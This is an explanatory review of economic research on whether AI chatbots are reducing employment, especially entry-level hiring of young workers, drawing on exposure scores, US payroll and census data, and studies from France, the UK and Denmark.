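# Does AI reduce the number of jobs? The evidence on displacement, new work and retraining

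## How automation removes, changes and creates jobs

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Looms, tractors, industrial robots and spreadsheets are examples. The newest form uses large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write, summarise, translate and program on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have disagreed about whether this kind of AI is reducing the number of jobs. The question is hard to settle partly because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once, and because a technology that removes work in one firm can add it in another.

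### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job is a set of tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. One task of an acute care nurse, for example, is to set up and monitor ventilators. The researchers thought there would be few occupations in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work. Automation therefore affects jobs only indirectly, through their tasks. If software takes over two of a clerk's ten tasks, the employer might employ fewer clerks, keep them all and process more paper, or give them other work.

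Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out the model that most economists now use to think about this. It has three forces:

- Machines take over tasks that people did. This is displacement, and taken alone it lowers the demand for labour.
- Production becomes cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken.
- New tasks appear in which people do better than machines, and these raise the demand for labour again.

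In the model, the second and third forces don't necessarily make up for the first. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to US industry data, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, to a weaker flow of new tasks, and to slow productivity growth. Slow productivity growth matters because a machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces displaces that worker just as fully as a much better machine would, but hardly lowers prices.

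### A worked example

To illustrate the second force, consider an industry in which 1,000 people each prepare 100 tax returns a year and charge $500 per return. New software raises output per worker by 25%, to 125 returns. Each return then takes 20% less labour, so if labour is the only cost, competition pushes the price down by 20%, to $400.

What happens to employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity that customers buy responds to the price. Write $g$ for the rise in output per worker and $\varepsilon$ for the elasticity. The price falls to $1/(1+g)$ of its old level, so the quantity sold grows by a factor of $(1+g)^{\varepsilon}$. Dividing by the new output per worker gives employment:

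$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = \frac{(1+g)^{\varepsilon}}{1+g} = (1+g)^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

| Price elasticity of demand | Returns sold | Workers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111,803 | 894 | −11% |
| 1 | 125,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 156,250 | 1,250 | +25% |

The same software, with the same productivity gain, cuts jobs by about a tenth in one case and increases them by a quarter in another. Knowing what a technology can do is therefore not enough to predict whether it will raise or lower employment.

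The formula leans on several assumptions. Wages and hours per worker stay the same, the software itself costs nothing, the elasticity is constant, firms pass the whole saving on to customers, and no new tasks appear. Some of these matter a great deal. Suppose wages make up only half the cost of a return and the other half does not move. The price then falls by 10% instead of 20%, and with an elasticity of 2 the industry needs 988 workers. A gain of 250 jobs has turned into a loss of 12. (The result is the same if labour is the only cost and firms keep half the saving as profit.)

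The example also covers only one industry. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about $44.7 million on tax returns where they used to spend $50 million, and they can spend the difference on something else, made by other people. Overall employment can therefore hold steady when one industry loses jobs, though this doesn't help a tax preparer who cannot do the other work.

### What shrinks, and how it shrinks

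An industry is a group of employers that sell similar things, while an occupation is a group of workers who do similar work. An accountant at a hospital belongs to the health care industry and the accounting occupation, and a study that finds a decline in one does not show a decline in the other. Elasticity of demand describes a product, and therefore the industry that sells it, whereas tasks are part of occupations. AI could halve the number of tax preparers in an industry that still grows because it hires advisers and salespeople. Researchers can score industries or occupations for exposure to AI. Eloundou and colleagues found high scores for industries that process information and lower ones for manufacturing, agriculture and mining.

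Employment can also fall without layoffs. The number of people in a group of jobs changes by hires (people entering) minus separations (people leaving). A firm with 100 staff that normally loses 20 a year and hires 20 will have 90 after a year if it hires only 10, even if it lays nobody off. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported roughly this pattern, with few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are all customers of one AI company, so their accounts illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence of how common it is.

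Layoffs push up unemployment, but slower hiring is hard to see in the usual statistics. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) point out in *Labor Market Impacts of AI* that young people who fail to get a first job often have no previous occupation for a survey to record, and some leave the labour force, for example to study. A firm may also keep its staff but cut their hours or hold down their pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that firms had adjusted mainly through the number of people they employed and had changed pay little, so a study of wages alone would have missed most of the adjustment.

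### How researchers score exposure to AI

To identify which jobs AI could affect, researchers use AI exposure scores, which measure how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. The scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 remain the most widely used. They had people, and separately GPT-4, rate whether an LLM could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task counted as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, as exposed with extra software if someone would first have to build a tool around the model, and otherwise as not exposed.

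Three scores measure an occupation's exposure. Alpha counts only the directly exposed tasks, beta adds tasks exposed only with extra software at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four exposed only with extra software, scores 0.2 on alpha, 0.4 on beta and 0.6 on zeta. On the beta score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

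These are judgements about feasibility, by people who mostly did not do the jobs themselves. Eloundou and colleagues called their threshold of one half "somewhat arbitrary", did not forecast adoption, and did not distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help with. They also noted the odd result that barbers came out as reasonably exposed, which they attributed to ignoring how much each task matters to the job.

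*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an older score by Felten and co-authors, who asked 2,000 survey respondents whether ten kinds of AI application could be used for each of 52 human abilities. They then scored 774 occupations by the abilities they require.

Usage data show which tasks people already use AI for, rather than which tasks it could do. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the maker of Claude, matches samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. Anthropic's January 2026 report found more than 3,000 work tasks in Claude's chat application, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. The index also separates automating use, in which AI does a task in a worker's place, from complementary use, in which it helps a worker do the task. Anthropic's June 2026 report classes a conversation as automated when the user hands over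 a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. In the January data, complementary use made up just over half of the chats, while automating use dominated the traffic from businesses that had built Claude into their own software.

Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Massenkoff and McCrory give fully automated use full weight and complementary use half, then average the scores over each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were theoretically feasible, but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and 30% of workers, including cooks,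 bartenders and lifeguards, scored zero.

### Where the scores disagree

Theoretical measures of AI exposure broadly overlap with measures of observed use. Massenkoff and McCrory found that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks seen in Claude's traffic as feasible. But the two kinds of measure can rank the same job very differently. For example, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, according to a 2026 Brookings review of the research.

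Even the feasibility ratings depend on the rater. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer AI models rate the same tasks with the 2023 rubric, and the models' average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold. Newer models can also find less exposure than in the original scores. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), seven models judged more tasks not exposed at all, and placed 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes where exposure depends on extra software, compared with 41% in the original scores.

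Measures of AI exposure agree more on how occupations rank than on their levels of exposure. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a new exposure score had a correlation of about 0.91 or 0.92 with the beta score, depending on which of three AI models did the rating. But the correlation dropped to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the comparison covered only the tasks left after screening out physical work. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from both scores rating desk work as more exposed than manual work, which is undisputed. Most claims about AI and employment depend on the harder comparison between one desk job and another.

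Usage data have a different problem, which is that chatbot users don't represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment. They rebuilt the observed exposure score with usage data from different sources and kept the rest of their employment analysis the same. Swapping Claude's consumer data for its business data reversed the sign of the estimated effect. When they reweighted the consumer-based score to match the actual workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Relying on a single usage-based score is therefore probably risky.

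None of these scores forecasts job loss because, as the worked example shows, each covers at most the first of the three forces. They don't measure how much more customers will buy at a lower price or which new tasks will appear, and the feasibility scores don't even distinguish replaced workers from assisted ones. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call them "signals, not forecasts". Massenkoff and McCrory themselves cite a precedent for caution. A well-known attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had grown healthily.

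### Comparing groups over time

Exposure scores are useful for sorting workers into groups to compare, often five equal groups called exposure quintiles. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Suppose that between 2022 and 2025, employment of young people fell from 1,000 to 900 in exposed occupations, or 10%, and from 2,000 to 1,960 in unexposed ones, or 2%. Researchers use the 2% as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the exposed group without AI, and attribute the remaining 8 percentage points, or 80 jobs, to AI. This works only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. If the exposed group was already falling behind by 5 points every three years before 2022, and that trend would have continued, only 3 points can be attributed to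 AI. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that hit exposed occupations harder, such as a correction after heavy hiring in the pandemic.

The method measures a gap between groups, not a total, so if AI cut hiring by the same percentage in both, the estimate would be zero. The value of a null result, an estimate that researchers cannot distinguish from zero, depends on how large an effect it rules out. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers. They estimated that they would have detected a rise of about 1 percentage point relative to unexposed workers, but they could have missed a smaller one.

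Researchers using these tools and largely the same data have reached three positions. The first is that AI is already closing entry-level jobs to workers in their early twenties, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The second is that nobody can yet trace an overall loss of jobs to AI, though it may be affecting particular groups. Brookings and *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), come close to this view. The third is that AI creates work as well as removing it, because lower costs raise demand and new tasks appear that need people.

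## The case that AI is already reducing entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Good Morning America reported that he thought this could happen by 2030. His company builds and sells AI, and today's employment statistics can neither confirm nor refute his forecast. The economists closest to his view argue more narrowly that since about the end of 2022, firms have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the work most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs.

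### Why beginners would lose out first

The argument starts from a distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words, such as knowing which client will pay late. Because LLMs learn from text, they should be better at applying codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but very little experience.

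In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis adds that the same task can be the expert part of one person's job and the routine part of another's. Suppose a junior analyst drafts reports and a senior analyst decides whether to trust them. Software that drafts reports does most of what the firm hired the junior to do, while the senior gains time for work that requires experience. The firm can benefit without dismissing anyone by leaving the next junior vacancy unfilled, and last year's juniors are already gaining the experience that the software lacks.

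Davis tested this idea on wages in 205 US occupations. For each one, he measured the experience premium, which is how much more experienced workers earn than beginners. The median was 40%, with less than 10% for fast-food cooks and more than 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. Where the premium was zero, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with greater AI exposure (by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations). Where the premium was very high, the same difference in exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Both results fit the theory, but the effects are small, and wages are only indirect evidence about hiring. Davis also warns that firms that stop training beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff.

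### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence on jobs themselves comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who revised their payroll study in August 2026 with data up to June. The study uses records from ADP, a payroll company serving firms that employ over 26 million US workers. The researchers kept only firms present in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

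This design, called a balanced panel, prevents changes in ADP's customer base from looking like changes in employment. If a large bank signed up in 2024, the number of bank tellers in the raw records would jump even if no bank had hired one. But the panel leaves out new firms and firms that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that entered or left the records, though both samples consist of ADP clients, which are larger than the average US employer.

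They then sorted workers by age and by the exposure score of their occupation, using the beta ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Their first finding was that there had been no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the panel rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The decline is among workers aged 22 to 25:

| Occupations, workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Contribution to the age group's total |
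|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 57% | −11% | −6.3 points |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 43% | +10% | +4.3 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2.0 points |

The study's headline figure compares the first two rows. Of every 1,000 young people in the exposed occupations in November 2022, 890 jobs remained in June 2026. If those occupations had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19%:

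$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Only 110 of those 210 jobs disappeared. The other 100 are growth that did not happen, and counting them as a loss assumes that exposed occupations would also have grown by 10% without AI. The comparison can also count the same loss twice. If someone fails to find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job instead, the exposed group loses one worker and the comparison group gains one, so one lost opening widens the gap by two workers. The 2% fall for the whole age group avoids this problem. It is much smaller than 19%, but every older age group in the panel grew over the same period, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

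That contrast with older workers is one of the stronger parts of the case. In a longer panel of firms starting in 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. For each age group over 30, the same estimate was between −1 and +3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A slump in demand for an occupation's output should hurt its older workers too, but a general slowdown in hiring would also hit beginners hardest.

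The gap has kept widening. By the same measure it was 15% with data to July 2025, and 19% with data to June 2026. (The 13% that many reports quote from the first version isn't comparable, because it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm.)

The researchers also separated hires from departures. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Dismissals would have pushed departures up in the exposed occupations. The gap between the two groups appeared in hiring rates instead, as the theory predicts. But the pattern may not hold everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

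### Automating and complementary use

If AI is causing these declines, they should be largest where people use it to do tasks in place of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index. They included automating use, complementary use and the overall amount of use in a single regression, so each estimate held the other two constant.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower where automating use was one standard deviation higher. This association weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear association with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2 points higher where complementary use was more common. Newer releases of the index, which include business traffic as well as consumer chats, gave similar results.

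The researchers consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. It is more specific than a correlation with exposure to AI, because many things could have hurt office work in general, but fewer would have hurt mainly young people in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. The usage data is the weakest part of the evidence, since Claude's users don't represent the workforce as a whole.

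Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared states. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states where Claude use was highest relative to the labour force, and fell least in the states where Claude use was lowest. The states with the highest use may also have the most technology firms, so this is weaker evidence.

Support for the theory of codified (textbook) knowledge is mixed. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for codified knowledge was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it is hard to separate AI's effect on jobs that rely on this knowledge from other changes affecting graduates.

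The finding that firms have changed base pay little also holds for young new hires, whose real starting pay had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. However, the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid, exposed occupations.

### How far the payroll results reach

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision. The gap remains after several of their checks on rival explanations, but shrinks when they account for education.

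The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate was not distinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, partly, it seems, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% is probably best read as a figure for ADP's clients, and the evidence for a large effect is strongest in white-collar industries.

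### What government records add

Administrative records, which aren't limited to ADP's payroll customers, show a similar decline. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker of the US Census Bureau used records that match employees to their employers, and sorted the industries in each state into five groups by exposure to AI. In the most exposed group, hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after the release of ChatGPT. Over the next ten quarters, their employment fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The link between exposure and fewer young hires appeared in most sectors, but Tucker also found some evidence that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

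The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, which Tucker attributes to the smaller number of people employed. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, so it can recover even if the lost openings don't come back. If an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 200 a year, its rate is 20%. After it shrinks to 880 workers, 176 hires are enough to bring the rate back to 20%.

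Tucker groups jobs by industry, which measures exposure to AI less precisely than Stanford's grouping by occupation because each industry mixes exposed and unexposed work. Still, the two studies used different records and groupings, and both traced the decline to hiring, which makes that finding more credible.

Neither study can show what happened to the people firms did not hire. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) addresses this gap by linking graduates' college records to their later employment and earnings, so a computer science graduate who ends up working in a café stays in the data. The records cover 952 institutions and about 35% of US college graduates (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

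Orr and colleagues scored each major's exposure to AI based on the tasks in the occupations its graduates had usually entered. They then sorted the majors into ten groups and kept the groups fixed. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering were among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

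After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Orr and colleagues compare the earnings loss to that of graduating into a large recession. About half of the loss came from lower earnings within the sectors that hired these graduates, and the rest came from a shift into lower-paying sectors, such as restaurants and retail. With this kind of shift, one lost opening could count twice in the Stanford gap.

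Lower earnings within sectors can be consistent with the Stanford finding that pay has hardly changed, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared pay within occupations, while Orr and colleagues followed people. If a software company hires a graduate for its help desk instead of as a developer, that graduate earns less even though neither job's pay has changed. Fewer hours or smaller bonuses could have the same effect.

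The losses shrank as graduates gained experience and changed jobs, but the most exposed group did not fully recover within the period studied. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that this group's earnings had begun to weaken before ChatGPT was released, although they fell substantially further afterwards. He considers the study some of the strongest evidence so far that AI is adding to graduates' difficulties, but thinks it cannot show how much of the damage AI caused.

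### Young people who never enter

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco, examines the point at which young people drop out of exposed work. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. Unlike the payroll data, this survey follows people who are out of work. For people aged 20 to 24, the employment share of the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

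The change was among people who had been outside the labour force, a group that includes students. The share of young entrants who went into a highly exposed job without first being unemployed had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since its peak in November 2023. Layoffs do not explain the change, because young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Nor does the chance of finding work among those already unemployed, which changed much as it did for other groups.

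This fits the theory well, but the numbers are small. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the US labour force, so a fall of 0.9 percentage points among them amounts to less than 0.1% of the whole. Atkinson and Yamco estimate that even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points. They also caution that something else associated with AI exposure, such as education, could be responsible. In a later article from the same bank, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) is less guarded and concludes that generative AI appears to have reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

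### France and the United Kingdom

Evidence from other countries is useful because their labour markets differ from the American one. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

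Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. The French results therefore support the claim that beginners have fewer openings, but not the claim that there are fewer jobs overall. The comparison between firms also weakens the case that AI is causing a wider loss of work, since firms that use AI heavily should be the first to shrink.

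Klein Teeselink studied the labour market effects of generative AI in the United Kingdom in 2025. SIEPR reports that researchers have found negative effects there on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, similar to those in the United States.

### Whether the data lag behind the technology

People who expect much larger losses argue that employment data describe the past. A firm has to adopt a new model, work out what it can do and change its recruitment plans before any effect can appear, and the statistics come out later still. Tucker's ten quarters of data end in mid-2025. AI has improved quickly in the meantime. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, its scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7%, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

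AI adoption is also rising. Dodini and Smith report in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Fairlie and Wu (2026) suggest in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that 2026 might be the first year when workplace use was widespread enough for researchers to detect effects on new graduates.

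This is a reasonable argument about the future, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence about the past. If workplace use of AI became widespread only around 2026, AI is a surprising explanation for a fall in hiring that Tucker says began immediately after ChatGPT's release. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention anticipation as one reason AI's effects are hard to measure. In that case, the early decline would reflect managers' expectations more than work that AI was already doing.

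Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years. In an early test, Fairlie and Wu found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. But a graduate working in a restaurant counts as employed, so unemployment figures would miss much of the damage that Orr and colleagues found.

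## The case that no overall job loss can yet be traced to AI

Economists who doubt that AI has reduced employment overall generally accept that young people have had a harder time finding work since 2022. But they point out that total employment has grown, that unemployment has not clearly risen more among workers exposed to AI than among others, and that firms using AI have not shrunk. Both can be true, because firms can stop hiring juniors while they and the economy keep growing. The evidence from firms is the strongest because it compares employers who adopted AI with employers who didn't, while most other studies can only compare occupations by their exposure scores.

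### Employment totals and the mix of occupations

Total employment has grown even in the ADP payroll records that show the decline among 22- to 25-year-olds. In Canada, employment edged up by 24,000 to 21.1 million in November 2026, and the unemployment rate fell to 6.4%, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026*. Totals like these would reveal a collapse but could hide a moderate loss. If employment grew by 6% with AI and would have grown by 8% without it, the total would look healthy despite a large loss of jobs to AI.

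The mix of occupations is a better guide, because a general boom or slump affects it less. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks this mix. Its researchers argued in a 2025 article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. Instead, they found that the labour market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Shifts in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

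A stable occupational mix can hide changes within an occupation. If a company replaces five junior programmers with five senior ones, it still employs the same number of programmers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 85% of young US graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, but an occupation can also grow while employers hire fewer beginners into it. This happened in the most exposed fifth of occupations in the ADP data.

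Exposure scores differ, so a null result could also depend on which one the researchers chose. The analysis in the Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* (August 2025) used five scores and also covered people who switched jobs or left the labour force. It found no clear signs of disruption.

Falling demand for workers exposed to AI should also hold down their pay. But Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed US occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations whose exposure rose more with others that had similar workforces. Over three years, employment and unemployment did not change significantly, while average real hourly pay rose by about 2% and the average working week by 12 minutes.

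However, the same paper attributes these increases to changes in who held the jobs and in the mix of part-time and full-time work, rather than to higher pay or longer hours for individual workers. Average pay can rise because firms hire fewer beginners. In an office with eight senior staff on $50 an hour and two juniors on $25, the average is $45. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $47, although nobody has had a raise. Higher average pay in exposed occupations is therefore weak evidence that beginners are doing well.

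### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. By contrast, a fall in job advertisements for one role may do little harm if openings increase in a related role. Using the Current Population Survey, they compared the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure to AI to the 30% who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and its small estimated rise was indistinguishable from zero.

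Large differences between the groups make the comparison less secure. Before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Unemployment rose much more among the unexposed during the pandemic, because more of them worked in person. An economic shock unrelated to AI could therefore widen or narrow the unemployment gap again.

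Massenkoff and McCrory say their comparison should detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group would double from 3% to 6%. They can rule out a rise that large. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated the comparison with data to January 2026 and got a tighter result. They estimated that the gap had widened by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.58).

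A rise of just 0.2 points could accompany a noticeable loss of jobs, because unemployment counts people only while they are looking for work. Meng and Chen put the share of unemployed people who find work or stop looking each month at 45%, so the average spell of unemployment lasts a little over two months. If 1% of exposed workers lost their jobs to AI every year, about 0.08% would become unemployed each month, and only about 0.2% would be unemployed because of AI at any one time. By the same arithmetic, the rise in unemployment from losses of 3% a year would still fall within the confidence interval. Many of these people would find other work, so exposed occupations would lose more jobs than the economy as a whole.

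Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI was flat, but that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in these occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no similar decline among workers over 25. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. The study therefore supports the claim that exposed workers as a whole have not suffered, and gives weaker support to the claim that beginners have.

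### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu's null result for new graduates rests on more recent data. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and focused on June, July and August, when most new graduates look for work. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly 2 percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so summer rates should be compared with those of earlier summers. Comparing a summer rate with the 5.6% that SIEPR reports for new graduates in early 2026, for example, could make a seasonal difference look like an effect of AI.

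The summer unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3% in 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but the wider measure showed no statistically significant increase in 2026 either. This answers the objection that discouraged graduates are left out of the statistics, but the wider measure still misses graduates working in jobs below their qualifications.

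Their comparison with young people without degrees also counts against a large effect. If AI were closing the office jobs that new graduates usually enter, graduates' unemployment should have risen significantly faster than that of young people without degrees, but it did not. The Economic Policy Institute similarly argues that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees, which a weak job market for all young workers explains more simply than AI does. AI could still have made it slightly harder for graduates to find work, and one summer of survey data would probably not show it.

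A Statistics Canada study suggests that young people may be finding it harder to get work but that AI is not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). AI is unlikely to have caused the decline in those jobs, though it could have worsened the decline in more exposed ones.

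### The Danish study of workers and workplaces

Occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so the best test would compare similar people and firms that did and did not adopt it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, came closest to this. Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers to answer a survey in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. The respondents worked in 11 highly exposed occupations:

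- accountants, financial advisers and legal professionals
- software developers and IT support specialists
- customer support specialists, office clerks and HR professionals
- journalists, marketing professionals and teachers

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to the Danish tax authorities' monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations. These records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They cover everyone at the respondents' workplaces, including people who later left, so the researchers could follow employment at each workplace as well as the respondents' careers.

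Denmark is a useful place for this test because its workers have taken up AI about as quickly as Americans, and its firms can hire and dismiss staff at similarly low cost. About 43% of employers in the survey encouraged staff to use chatbots, 21% merely allowed it and 6% prohibited it. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so otherwise similar firms often made different choices.

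At first sight, chatbot users did well. Those whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged them. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups were already earning more before ChatGPT existed, and the difference-in-differences estimates of what changed after November 2022 were close to zero:

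| Comparison | Outcome | Size of effect ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use chatbots and workers who don't | Earnings and recorded hours | More than 2% |
| Workplaces that encourage chatbots and workplaces that don't | Total hours worked | More than 2% |
| The same workplaces | Early-career workers' share of jobs | More than a third of a percentage point |
| The same workplaces | Monthly job creation and destruction | More than 0.5% of employment |

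Earnings hadn't changed even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no significant effects in any of the 11 occupations taken separately, though those estimates are less precise. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, people employed there since before chatbots arrived had not lost hours either.

The method did detect that chatbot users had become more likely to switch occupations, which suggests it was not simply too weak to find anything. By December 2024, users were working about 4% of a full-time job more in their latest occupation, relative to non-users. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, but there were too few of them to raise users' average earnings.

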